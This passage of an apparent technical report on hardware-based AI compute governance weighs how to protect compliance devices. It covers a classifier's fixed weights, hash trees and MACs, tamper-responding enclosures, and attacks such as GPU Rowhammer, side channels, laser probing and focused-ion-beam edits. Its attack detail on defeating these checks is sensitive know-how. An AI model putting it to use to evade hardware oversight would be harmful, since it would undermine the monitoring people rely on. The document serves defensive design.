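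Their own attack was the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, for 30 hours on each of four memory banks. The card's GDDR6 memory has a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it appears to track only 16 rows in each bank. The researchers got past it and caused eight bit flips. They used some of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to as little as 0.02%. Flips in the least important bits had almost no effect.

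The researchers had switched off the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. They and Nvidia both recommended switching it on, which slows machine learning programs by 3–10%. ECC on these cards appears to use one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two, but three flips may cause it to "correct" the wrong bit. The researchers found only eight flips, spread over four banks, and no two were close enough together to prevent correction.

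That advice became outdated about a year later, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to concentrate accesses on the rows that cause bit flips. With ECC off, the A6000 produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, and a related card, the A5000, about 377,000. The worst DDR4 memory in servers and desktops produces about 550,000. At this density, several flips often fall within the same 16 bytes. Across four banks on each of four cards, Lin and colleagues counted 387 double flips and two triple flips.

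They then repeated the test on the A6000 with ECC switched on. In four banks they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that ECC wrongly treated as a correctable error, so the card carried on with false data. A detected uncorrectable error stops every program on the card, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and programs can keep reading the corrupted data until then. A compliance device should therefore delay each verdict by longer than this and discard it if an error appears.

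Page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations, are a more valuable target than the weights stored in the same GPU memory. By corrupting a page table, Lin and colleagues gained read and write access to all of the card's memory, then took control of the host computer. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute. With ECC on, they needed four days to find suitable bit flips and under two minutes to use them. An owner with this control could replace an entire classifier instead of searching for its most vulnerable bit.

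Neither team found any flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in the H100 and B200. This is encouraging but does not prove that such memory is safe. It can correct single errors on the chip, which may hide flips from a tester, and laboratory tests have flipped bits in an older generation of it after around 20,000 accesses. GPUHammer also notes that in Nvidia's confidential mode, an outsider cannot place data next to the victim's. That restriction would not protect a checking model that shares an accelerator with the owner's job.

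GPUThor recommends stronger error correction (ECC), or memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. These measures would help against Rowhammer, but not against an owner with an interposer. ECC uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the memory wires can write altered data with a matching code.

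### Why encryption does not protect integrity

Encryption uses a secret key, but it can still leave weights open to change. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) proposes an encryption engine for small accelerators that share memory with an ordinary processor. Naskar showed the need for secrecy by using ordinary administrator rights on an Nvidia Jetson board to copy every weight of three models from memory. In the proposed design, the weights stay encrypted in memory, and the engine decrypts 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them.

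The engine uses a method called counter mode. From the key and the memory address it computes a string of random-looking bits, the keystream *k*, and combines this with the data *p*:

*c* = *p* ⊕ *k*

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of *p* flips wherever *k* has a 1. Applying *k* again turns the ciphertext *c* back into *p*. Suppose four bits of a weight are 0101 and the keystream is 0011, so the memory holds 0110. If an attacker changes the first stored bit, giving 1110, the engine decrypts it to 1101. The attacker has flipped only the first bit of the weight, without needing the key. An attacker who knows the original weight *p* can change it to any value *p*′ by writing *c* ⊕ *p* ⊕ *p*′ to memory.

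Naskar acknowledges that an attacker with physical access could corrupt weights in this way undetected, and calls this the most important gap to close before the design is ready for production. On Intel's and AMD's servers, an attacker without the key can only scramble whole blocks, but the processor still accepts a scrambled block as data.

Detecting changes also takes more time than keeping data secret. The keystream depends only on the key and the address, so the engine can compute it while waiting for the memory to respond. On an Intel laptop processor, Naskar measured 4.2 nanoseconds to compute a keystream in software and 71.6 nanoseconds to fetch the data. Naskar therefore projects that the engine would reach 98.4% of the memory's full speed. This figure comes from a model because nobody has made the chip. An integrity check depends on the data itself, so it cannot finish until all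 the data has arrived.

### Three ways to check weights

The simplest check is to hash the whole weight file once at load, as in secure boot. At the speed that Chantasantitam and colleagues reported for PAL\*M, hashing 8 gibibytes (GiB), roughly the size of a language model that checks instruction logs, would take about 15 seconds. This check is enough if the weights then stay in on-processor memory that nobody else can write to. If they are kept in external memory, it would not detect a bit flip that happens after loading.

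Alternatively, the device can store a MAC beside each block of weights. For a block with data *d* at address *a*, the tag is

*t* = MAC(*K*, *a* ‖ *d*)

where *K* is a secret key inside the chip. The device recomputes the tag each time it reads the block and refuses the block if the two differ. The address has to be part of the calculation, because otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks along with their tags.

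The third method is a hash tree, which uses no secret key. To build one for 8 GiB of weights, the authority would:

1. divide the file into blocks of 4 kibibytes (KiB) and compute a 32-byte hash of each
2. put these hashes, in order, into nodes of 128 hashes, which also come to 4 KiB each, and hash every node
3. repeat the second step until only one hash, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes | Size |
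|---|---|---|
| Blocks of weights | 2,097,152 | 64 MiB |
| First level of nodes | 16,384 | 512 KiB |
| Second level of nodes | 128 | 4 KiB |
| Third level, the root | 1 | 32 bytes |

The tree takes about 64.5 MiB, or 0.79% of the weights' size. Only the root has to be inside the chip, and the device can take it from the signed manifest. The rest can sit in the same exposed memory as the weights. To check a block, the device hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the node above. It then hashes that node and checks it against the next node up, and so on to the root. Changing a weight changes every hash on this path, so the last one will not match the root.

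A device with another 516 KiB of on-chip memory could keep the upper hashes there after checking them once. It would then fetch one 4 KiB node from external memory for every 128 blocks it read in order, which adds about 0.8% to its memory traffic.

MACs often take up more space in practice because designers attach them to smaller blocks. Processors usually fetch memory in lines of 64 bytes. An 8-byte MAC for each line adds 12.5%, or 1 GiB for these weights. With one MAC per 4 KiB block, the total would be only 16 MiB. A hash tree over 64-byte lines would need 4 GiB for its lowest level alone, half as much as the weights.

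Large blocks can also waste data transfer, because the device must fetch a whole block to check any part of it. Naskar calculates that an accelerator that needs 128 bytes but must fetch 4 KiB moves 32 times as much data as necessary. Some layers do use pieces this small. For fixed weights, the authority can reduce the waste by arranging the file so that pieces the network uses together share a block.

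### Why fixed weights are easier to protect

When memory contents can change, a MAC on each block is not enough to detect a replay. The processor also needs a counter for every block and a tree to protect the counters, as in the first SGX chips.

Fixed weights need neither counters nor a tree to protect against replay. Between updates, each address has only one valid value, so an old copy of a block is identical to the current one and replaying it changes nothing. The device can therefore rely on MACs stored in external memory. Naskar's outline of an integrity check for Tessera includes both MACs and a tree, but either would be enough for weights that never change.

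An update is the exception, because some addresses then have both an old valid value and a new one. The authority can distinguish them by giving each version its own MAC key or by including the version number in every tag. With a hash tree, the device replaces the root, so any old blocks that an attack like DDRop leaves in memory don't match the new root. The firmware must use the anti-rollback counter to reject old roots.

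This simplification applies only to the weights. A network's intermediate results and the device's verdicts change with every input, so they need counters or storage inside the chip.

Hash trees also withstand leaked secrets better than MACs do. An owner who extracts the MAC key can compute a valid tag for any weights. A hash tree has no secret to extract, so even an owner who has every key in the device, the full weight file and every hash in the tree would have to find a different block with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

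An owner who can overwrite the hash tree's root, or make the processor skip the hash comparison, can change the weights undetected without breaking the hash function. The authority's signing key must also stay safe, and neither a hash tree nor MACs with counters help if the owner has stolen the device's attestation key. A hash tree still looks like the better choice for a large set of fixed weights, with MACs and counters for the data that changes.

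In Naskar's outline, a failed check stops the transfer before the weights reach the accelerator. A compliance device should also withhold its verdict and record the failure. Ordinary memory errors would also cause failed checks, so the device should let ECC repair single-bit flips first. It can then reload the affected block from storage and check it again. A block that keeps failing, or a group of accelerators with far more failures than the rest, would give inspectors a reason to visit.

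### What the checks cost

In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several designs that encrypt an accelerator's memory and check its integrity. The first imitates Intel's original SGX, with counters and an integrity tree in external memory. The second follows MGX, a 2022 design that computes the counters on the chip and so keeps only the MACs in external memory. This is possible because neural networks use memory in a predictable order. The third is their own design, SeDA. They simulated thirteen networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and the other on a Samsung phone chip.

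| Design | Size of each checked block | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| SGX-style | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MGX-style | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX-style | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | Varies by layer | Under 1% | Almost none |

With 64-byte blocks, removing the stored counters and tree halves the slowdown. Fixed weights need neither, so the MGX rows give a better estimate of the slowdown from protecting them. Using larger blocks reduces the slowdown by about the same amount again.

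SeDA (Xuan et al.) eliminates most of the remaining overhead by combining message authentication codes (MACs). It computes a MAC for each block as the block arrives, XORs all the MACs in a layer, and compares only the result with a stored value. It can also keep a single value for all the model's weights. Because the order of the blocks does not affect the XOR result, an attacker could shuffle the blocks of a layer without detection. SeDA prevents this by including each block's position in its MAC.

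The method also relies on the MAC key staying secret. If it used plain hashes instead of MACs, an attacker could search for a set of altered blocks whose hashes combine to the right value. Because one value covers the whole model, the check completes only after the network has finished running. That delay is acceptable in a compliance device, which can wait for the check before signing a verdict.

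These percentages come from simulation, and the simulated server chip reads its memory at 20 gigabytes a second, about 150 times slower than an H100. None of the thirteen networks is a large modern language model. The ranking of the designs is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

For a chip as fast as the H100, the best available figure is still the 11% of computing power that Petrie and Aarne estimate for its memory traffic. They assume about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for authentication. At 3 terabytes a second, this comes to 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, out of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ that the chip can do with 8-bit numbers. (Their similar calculation for the slower PCIe connection prints the memory's speed by mistake, but the result, 0.5%, is right for the actual 128 gigabytes a second.)

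The estimate is explicitly rough. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only in circuits that multiply matrices, and those circuits cannot run an encryption algorithm. The 11% figure is more useful as a guide to how much extra circuitry and energy a dedicated engine would need.

It also covers every byte that crosses the memory connection, including the owner's own work. A compliance device could limit its checks to its own weights. Reading 8 GiB once at full speed takes the H100 about 2.9 milliseconds, and by the same arithmetic, authenticating and decrypting it adds about 0.3 milliseconds of work. This is negligible for a model that runs once a minute. A language model that reads long instruction logs is more demanding because it reads nearly all its weights for every token it writes.

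If even this is too much, the device can check a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for an interlock that cannot keep up with all its traffic. Suppose an owner has altered one block, and the device checks a random 1% of blocks each time it runs the network. The chance of missing the change is 99% after one run, 37% after 100 runs and 1% after 459. A language model would run 459 times in writing about a page of text, while a classifier that runs once a minute would take more than seven and a half hours. Sampling therefore suits reports about past use better than rules that block a job before it starts. The device must check the same copy of the block that it uses to run the network, because an interposer could return good data to a separate test read.

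### Weights that nobody can rewrite

A designer can avoid many of these checks by putting the weights where no command can change them. One option is one-time-programmable memory, which uses fuses or antifuses. An antifuse starts as an open circuit, and a high voltage permanently closes it. The manufacturer can write the weights after making the chip, so different chips can hold different versions. But blocks of this memory usually hold no more than a few million bits, and a classifier with ten million one-byte weights needs 80 million bits.

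This memory is also not quite permanent. An attacker who reaches the programming circuit could alter the weights by changing 0s to 1s, but not 1s to 0s. The designer can disable the circuit after the weights are written, or store each bit next to its opposite. Every valid pair is then 01 or 10, and any later programming produces 11, which the device can reject.

Mask ROM is denser because its contents are part of the pattern that the factory prints on the chip, so a bit needs at most one transistor, which is either connected or not. Static memory, the rewritable kind that processors use on the chip, needs six. For 8 GiB of weights, static memory would take about 412 billion transistors, five times as many as an H100 has. Mask ROM would take about 69 billion, which is still most of an H100's total. The small classifier would need only 480 million transistors even in static memory, or 0.6%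 of an H100. At that size, it is better to load the weights into static memory, check their hash, and disable writing until the next restart. This gives nearly the same protection as ROM, and the authority can still update the classifier.

Some companies and researchers want to build whole language models into silicon, mainly for speed. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. The company claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. This speed is possible because the weights sit next to the circuits that multiply by them and never cross a memory bus, which also means that attackers can't target the weights on the bus. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas reduced its weights to between three and six bits, with some loss of quality. An authority would have to test the reduced version, because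 that version would make the decisions.

The Hardwired-Neuron Language Processing Unit, a design published in 2025, applies the idea to a model with 120 billion parameters. Its designers estimated that the obvious approach would require at least $6 billion worth of photomasks, the templates used to print chips. They proposed storing the weights in the pattern of metal wires above the transistors, so that chips with different weights could share most of their masks. They estimated that this would cut the cost of the masks by a factor of 112. These figures come from a design study, not a finished chip.

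Hardwired models still have adjustable parts, and an attacker would start there. Taalas's chip lets users change the length of text the model can process, and it supports low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the output of the fixed ones. Developers use adapters to retrain a model with little computation. An owner who could load an adapter might make a hardwired classifier ignore a certain kind of training without changing its built-in weights. A compliance chip should either leave adapters out or check them as strictly as ordinary weights. The same applies to the prompt that tells a language model what to look for, and to the classification threshold.

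A hardwired chip may also have no path for reading its weights back, so it could not compute a hash of them for a report. A verifier could instead send it test inputs and compare the outputs, bit for bit, with those of a reference copy. This would catch a wrong model but probably not a flaw that someone had planted in the design and that few inputs trigger.

The biggest drawback of hardwiring is that the weights can't be updated. Once owners learn how to disguise a training run from a hardwired classifier, the disguise works on every chip until someone replaces the hardware. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, but an authority would then have to install it in every accelerator, possibly inside a sealed enclosure. A compromise is to hardwire the large early part of the network, which turns raw measurements into general features, and keep the last few layers in static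 memory. Those last layers determine the classification, so they need full protection, but they are small enough to stay on the chip. Updating them could correct some blind spots, but not those caused by information that the hardwired layers discard.

ROM also does little to keep the weights secret. A suitably equipped laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the pattern that holds the bits. Since every chip made from the same masks contains the same weights, the owner can learn all of them by destroying a few chips, but still cannot change the weights in the remaining chips. Antifuses are harder to read, but one of the winning entries in Raspberry Pi's competition used laboratory equipment to recover data from the RP2350's antifuse memory.

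A chip can still misread a permanent bit, as the RP2350 did in Cullen's attack on its one-time memory. Weights in ROM pass through similar reading circuits, and a fault there has the same effect as a flipped bit. The device should therefore hash what it reads from ROM, as it would with ordinary memory. If the weights are part of the arithmetic circuits, there is nothing to hash, and the device has to rely on repeated runs and test workloads.

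## Tamper-responding enclosures and attacks on the chip itself

Even if a compliance device rejects every altered block of weights, its owner could still cut the wire that carries the rejection, or read the signing key out of the chip under a microscope. The flexHEG enclosure is meant to guard against both attacks. A tamper-responding enclosure detects an attack while it is happening, then erases its secrets or disables the chip, whereas a tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces for an inspector to find later.

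### From sensor to response

Most tamper-responding enclosures have walls containing a conductive mesh of long, thin tracks, which zigzag so closely that a drill can't easily pass between them. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the tracks to detect breaks, which stop a track from conducting, and short circuits, which occur when two tracks touch.

Checking only whether each track conducts can miss a hole, because a bypass wire can keep current flowing around it. But the bypass shortens the path, which lowers the resistance. If it skips 2% of a 1,000-ohm track, the resistance falls by 20 ohms. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a five-degree rise in temperature could mask the fall. Designers can avoid this by comparing neighbouring tracks, which warm up together.

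The circuit can also measure capacitance, the amount of charge that two neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on how far apart the tracks are and what material is between them, so it can change when someone thins the wall or brings a metal tool close, even if no track breaks.

Radio sensing monitors the space inside an enclosure. A transmitter fills the metal case with radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect. A probe or any other new object changes the pattern.

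Some attacks leave the enclosure intact. Memory keeps its contents longer without power when it is very cold, so an attacker could chill a device, cut its power and read the keys before they fade. A temperature sensor lets the device erase the keys first. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and rapid changes of temperature. They suggest that several sensors should each be able to trigger the tamper response, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single part.

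The sensors have to work even when the device is unplugged in a warehouse, so the enclosure needs a battery. If the battery runs down, the device loses its keys just as it would in an attack.

### Erasing keys and disabling the chip

Erasure can be quick because the device only has to destroy one short key. If a 32-byte key encrypts all the other keys and the weights, destroying it makes them unreadable. For a compliance device, the attestation key is the most important one to erase, because without it an attacker who opens the enclosure cannot sign reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any that stops.

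The accelerator itself would still work after the device had erased its keys. An owner who no longer cared about reports could go on using it, so a promise about future use needs a way to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three:

- Capacitors charge during normal operation and, after an attack, release a voltage high enough to burn out critical circuits. This needs no change to the main chip, so a manufacturer could add it to existing designs.
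- Thousands or millions of antifuses sit throughout the chip, which works only while they are in a particular pattern. The device destroys the pattern by programming them. This is harder to bypass but has to be part of the original design.
- A layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, melts part of the chip after a small electrical pulse. This option is the most experimental, and it would also raise questions about fire safety and shipping.

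The tamper response has to finish before the attacker can stop it. Steve Weingart of IBM included shaped charges, explosives that produce a jet of metal, in his 2000 survey of physical attacks. A jet travelling at 8 kilometres a second would cross 5 centimetres in about six microseconds, long before a sensor that takes a millisecond to react could respond. Such an attack would be hard to hide, so it is mainly a concern when the attacker is openly adversarial. Spreading the sensors and their triggers around the enclosure makes it less likely that one blow disables them all.

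### Enclosures that need no battery

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small manufacturing differences into a secret. An enclosure PUF uses differences in the mesh's capacitances. No two meshes have exactly the same capacitances, so the device can derive a key by measuring its own mesh. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that this key decrypts the device's other secrets, and that damage to the mesh destroys it. This works without a battery or alarm, because the device doesn't store the key while its power is off, and an attacker who drills into the unplugged enclosure changes the mesh that the key depends on.

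Measurements also vary with temperature, humidity and age, so the device needs an error-correcting code. At manufacture, the device measures a string of bits *w* from the mesh, picks a random codeword *c*, and stores

*h* = *c* ⊕ *w*

At the next start it measures a slightly different string *w*′ and computes

*h* ⊕ *w*′ = *c* ⊕ (*w* ⊕ *w*′)

The result is the codeword with an error wherever the two measurements differ. If there are few enough errors, the code corrects them and the device recovers *c*, from which it derives the key.

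Suppose the code can correct 30 errors and the weather causes up to 20. The device will always recover its key after an attack that changes eight bits, but not after one that changes 40. A code that corrected fewer errors would detect smaller holes but might lock out an honest owner on a hot day. The designer also has to assume that an attacker will measure what is left of a damaged mesh and guess the rest. If the damage hides only 40 bits, there are about a trillion possibilities, which a computer can easily try.

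Deriving the key might take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while active sensors can react in about a millisecond. A PUF alone is therefore too slow to protect a running device, whose key is already in its registers and wiring. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) uses an enclosure design that adds faster detection. A compliance device could rely on the PUF while switched off and on active sensors while running, but it still could not disable an accelerator that someone opened while the power was off.

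A PUF inside the chip gives weaker protection than one in the enclosure's mesh, because an attacker has to damage the mesh to reach the chip. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the start-up pattern of a chip's memory, a common source of PUF keys, and modified a second chip to produce the same pattern.

### What enclosures have caught and missed

IBM's 4758 cryptographic coprocessor, on sale from 1998, is the classic tamper-responding device. The card protected banks' keys and could run the customer's own programs. Unmitigated Risk reports that it erased its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures.

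Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from the IBM 4758 security card in 2001 without touching its enclosure. They used the commands of IBM's banking software, which let an authorised user build keys from parts. By combining parts in unexpected ways, they made the card produce many related keys, so that a $995 circuit board could find one of them in about two days. With that key, they could make the card export the others. The attack required about 20 minutes with the card and one authorised user's permissions. IBM corrected the software. A compliance device will also accept requests from its owner, such as attestation challenges, licences and updates, so the commands that handle them need as much scrutiny as the enclosure.

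In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, examined two certified payment terminals that were common in British shops. Both had tamper sensors protecting the bank's keys, but the sensors did not cover the whole length of the wire that carried data between the customer's card and the processor. The researchers reached the wire on one terminal with a bent paper clip through an opening in a user-accessible compartment, and on the other with a needle through a small hole in the back. They could record card details and PINs without triggering a sensor, because the designers had left those parts of the wire unprotected. In a compliance device, a similarly exposed wire might carry power readings to the classifier.

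Newer prototypes have more published test results. In 2018 and 2019, Vincent Immler, later one of O'Gara's co-authors, and colleagues described enclosure PUFs that need no battery. They made 115 covers for one design, using a standard process for flexible circuit boards, and tested them against physical attacks and environmental changes. The system first checks each cover for broken or short-circuited tracks, then derives a key from the cover's capacitances. The team aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of the American certification standard, one level below the maximum.

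Paul Staat and colleagues tested radio sensing in a server case in 2022, using a machine that inserted needles precisely. Under ideal conditions, their anti-tamper radio detected a needle 0.1 millimetres wide once it was 16 millimetres inside. In a ten-day test in a running server, it could reliably detect only a needle 1 millimetre wide and 40 millimetres inside. Thinner or shallower probes could go undetected, which matters if a sensitive wire is near the wall. Petrie and Aarne add that the tests used only metal probes, and that a glass or plastic tool would disturb radio waves less.

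Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann proposed an inertial security module in 2022. It spins a fairly coarse mesh around the protected computer, so an attacker would have to work on a moving target. An accelerometer triggers an alarm if the mesh slows down. They built a prototype from ordinary parts to show that the mechanism works, which is weaker evidence of security than a long attempt by outsiders to break it.

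### What a level 4 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, has four levels. At level 3, a device needs a strong case or hard coating and must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a cover. It must also respond safely to abnormal voltages and temperatures, or pass tests showing that these conditions do not compromise it. At level 4, tamper detection must surround the whole device, so that cutting or drilling from any direction makes it erase the keys. The device must also actively respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures and have protection against induced faults.

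In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level 4 certificates, sold by IBM and Private Machines. The current number may differ, partly because NIST planned to move all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, to a historical list in September 2026. A buyer should check NIST's list for the exact model and firmware.

A certificate applies only to a defined part of a product. The 4758 held a level 4 certificate under the original standard, FIPS 140-1, but the certificate covered only the hardware and its basic firmware, not the banking software that Bond and Clayton attacked. A compliance device with a level 4 certificate could likewise contain an untested classifier and command interface.

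The testers also have far fewer resources than a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, describes the strongest attackers as operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft calls for tamper protection around an accelerator's cores and memory. It also relies on heavily guarded buildings, which would be little use against an attacker who owns the building.

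Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, although nobody has publicly broken the level 4 devices they list. They can't estimate the cost per device, the figure a treaty designer would most want. Opening 10,000 enclosures at $1 million each would cost $10 billion and probably attract attention, but at $1,000 each it would cost only $10 million. Certification tests don't measure this cost. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on protecting hardware against tampering by states, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among its unsolved problems.

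### Secrets that leak through a closed case

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, and so do its radio emissions. An attacker can use this to recover a key without opening the chip. AES, a common encryption method, combines each byte of a 16-byte input with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a table:

*v* = S(*p* ⊕ *k*)

The attacker knows the input byte *p* and tries all 256 values of the key byte *k*. For every input, each guess predicts a value *v* and therefore a slightly higher or lower power reading. Over many measurements, only the correct guess consistently matches the readings. Finding all 16 bytes of a 128-bit key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for trying every key.

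Signing keys can leak too, as the EUCLEAK attack showed. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which runs on the security chip in YubiKey login devices. An ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number *k* each time. If *h* is the message hash, *d* the private key and (*r*, *s*) the signature, then

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* *d*) mod *n*

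where *n* is a public constant. The chip's method of computing *k*⁻¹ took different steps for different values of *k*, and its emissions revealed those steps. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can calculate the private key *d*, because everything else in the equation is public.

SC Media puts the cost of the equipment at about $11,000. Roche needed only a few minutes of measurements. An attacker has to open the YubiKey's case to place a probe, but this doesn't destroy the chip. Gizmodo's *It's Possible to Clone YubiKeys Thanks to a Newly Discovered Vulnerability* notes that the attacker could reassemble the key and return it to its user. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack. Infineon fixed the library, and newer YubiKeys are safe. According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through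 about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme.

A chip can fail basic leakage tests and still be hard to attack. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports a successful attack on the target in Raspberry Pi's second security competition. The target resisted standard attacks that examine each measurement one moment at a time, and the researchers needed many attempts to get clean signals. They credit Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with greatly amplifying their analysis, although people had to provide the initial engineering and critical insights. If AI systems take over more of this work, the need for skilled labour will become a weaker barrier to such attacks.

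An enclosure keeps electromagnetic probes at a distance, and a busy accelerator produces a lot of electrical noise. But an owner can still measure power use through the cable that enters the enclosure, and can request as many signatures as the device will give. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, though twice as much noise typically requires about four times as many measurements. The device should therefore limit how often it signs, filter its power supply, and split each secret into random parts that it processes separately. Checking the hash of the weights uses no secret, so side channels threaten the device's reports more than its check on the weights.

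### Attacks inside the package

An attacker who gets through the enclosure can work on the silicon directly. The chip in a large accelerator usually lies face down, with its back towards the cooler. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so the attacker can use a microscope to observe the transistors through the back, avoiding the metal wiring on the front.

In optical probing, an attacker shines a laser at a transistor and measures tiny changes in the reflected light as the transistor switches. In 2017 Shahin Tajik and colleagues used this method to read decrypted data from a Xilinx FPGA without polishing or otherwise preparing the chip. They estimated that the whole analysis would take less than ten working days. The FPGA's features were 28 nanometres wide, far smaller than the roughly 1,000 nanometres their microscope could resolve, so small transistors alone are not a defence. *Automatic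 Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) automated much of the search for keys by training software on images from a chip whose key the attacker already knew.

Transistors also give off a few photons when they switch. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used this light to find the circuits that control debug access on the RP2350 A4, a revision that Raspberry Pi had strengthened after its first competition. Plin compared pairs of long exposures, with about 11 hours of imaging per comparison, and narrowed the search to about 0.006% of the chip's measured logic. Laser pulses there reopened debug access, and Plin recovered a 128-bit test secret even though the glitch detectors were at their highest setting.

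The chip stored its "debug disabled" setting in eight permanent copies, but an ordinary register could override them, and the laser changed that register. A compliance device should leave out this kind of override. The equipment cost about $250,000. Plin practised on the chip he later attacked, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could transfer the attack settings to a second chip.

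In microprobing, an older and more direct attack, the attacker exposes the chip's wiring and places fine needles on it to read the signals. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky announced that, after about six months of work, he had read protected data from an Infineon security chip of a type used in TPMs while the chip kept running. Many security chips have their own mesh above the wiring to detect needles, but a mesh on the front does not stop an attack from the back.

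A focused ion beam (FIB) can cut a chip's wires and deposit new ones. An attacker could use it to disconnect an alarm, or to make a hash comparison always return "match". This is one of the few invasive attacks that could directly defeat the protection of fixed weights, though only on one chip at a time.

The same instrument can also read secrets stored on a chip. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes using one to read the RP2350's antifuses, an attack that won a prize in Raspberry Pi's first competition. The team removed the metal layers above the antifuses and scanned the surface with a weak beam, which left an electric charge behind. The charge could drain away through programmed cells but not through blank ones, so the two differed in brightness in the image.

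The method destroys the chip. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that it would take one to two weeks to develop on practice chips, then one to two days for each target. A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars, but universities rent them for around $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. Even 16 hours at the highest rate would cost less than $10,000.

The supplier of the antifuse design had advertised the stored contents as virtually impossible to detect. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues conclude in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that such claims are untrue. The simple form of their attack shows only whether at least one cell in each pair is programmed. Storing every bit next to its opposite would therefore make all pairs look the same to this attack, though a more refined version might distinguish the two cells. Raspberry Pi's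 *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* confirms that the A4 revision does not fix this weakness.

### Intel's encrypted fuses

Chip makers can also encrypt the secrets in their fuses. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed* explains that an electron microscope can reveal which of a chip's fuses the factory has blown, although the process destroys the chip. On the Intel chips it studied, the fuses hold each chip's unique keys in encrypted form, so the images alone do not reveal the keys. But Intel used the same encryption key for every chip of a generation, and Positive Technologies says it extracted that key through a hardware flaw. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) replied that the work relied on vulnerabilities reported between 2017 and 2021.

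Intel's SGX had a similar weakness. When a researcher claimed to have extracted an SGX key in 2024, Intel (2024) pointed out that the key was still encrypted. In March 2026, Ermolov of Positive Technologies reported extracting a root key from a Gemini Lake processor. This "Global Wrapping Key" would remove that protection because, according to Intel (2026), it decrypts each device's own SGX key.

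The 2026 result, which Unmitigated Risk describes as a key taken from hardware fuses, did not require imaging the fuses. Intel attributes it to old vulnerabilities that unlock a debug mode on machines without current updates and correct factory settings. The company says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and not TDX. Intel has since changed its attestation service to point to a security advisory for Gemini Lake.

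| Attack | Target | Cost | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic analysis (EUCLEAK) | Infineon security chip | About $11,000 | Minutes of measurements | Yes |
| Optical probing (Tajik and colleagues) | Xilinx FPGA | Laboratory microscope, which an attacker can rent | Under 10 working days | Yes |
| Photon emission and laser (Plin) | RP2350 A4 | About $250,000 | About 11 hours of imaging per comparison, plus laser scans | Yes |
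| Microprobing (Tarnovsky) | Infineon security chip | Laboratory equipment | About six months, including development | Yes |
| Antifuse imaging (Zonenberg and colleagues) | RP2350 | Under $10,000 a chip if rented | 1–2 weeks to develop, then 1–2 days a chip | No |
| Debug flaws (Positive Technologies) | Intel Gemini Lake | Not published by Intel | Not published by Intel | Yes |

Destructive attacks are worthwhile only if the secret is worth more than the chip, as a key shared by every device clearly is. If each device has its own key, an owner would have to destroy 10,000 chips to collect 10,000 keys. At a day and a half per chip, this would take about 41 years with one instrument.

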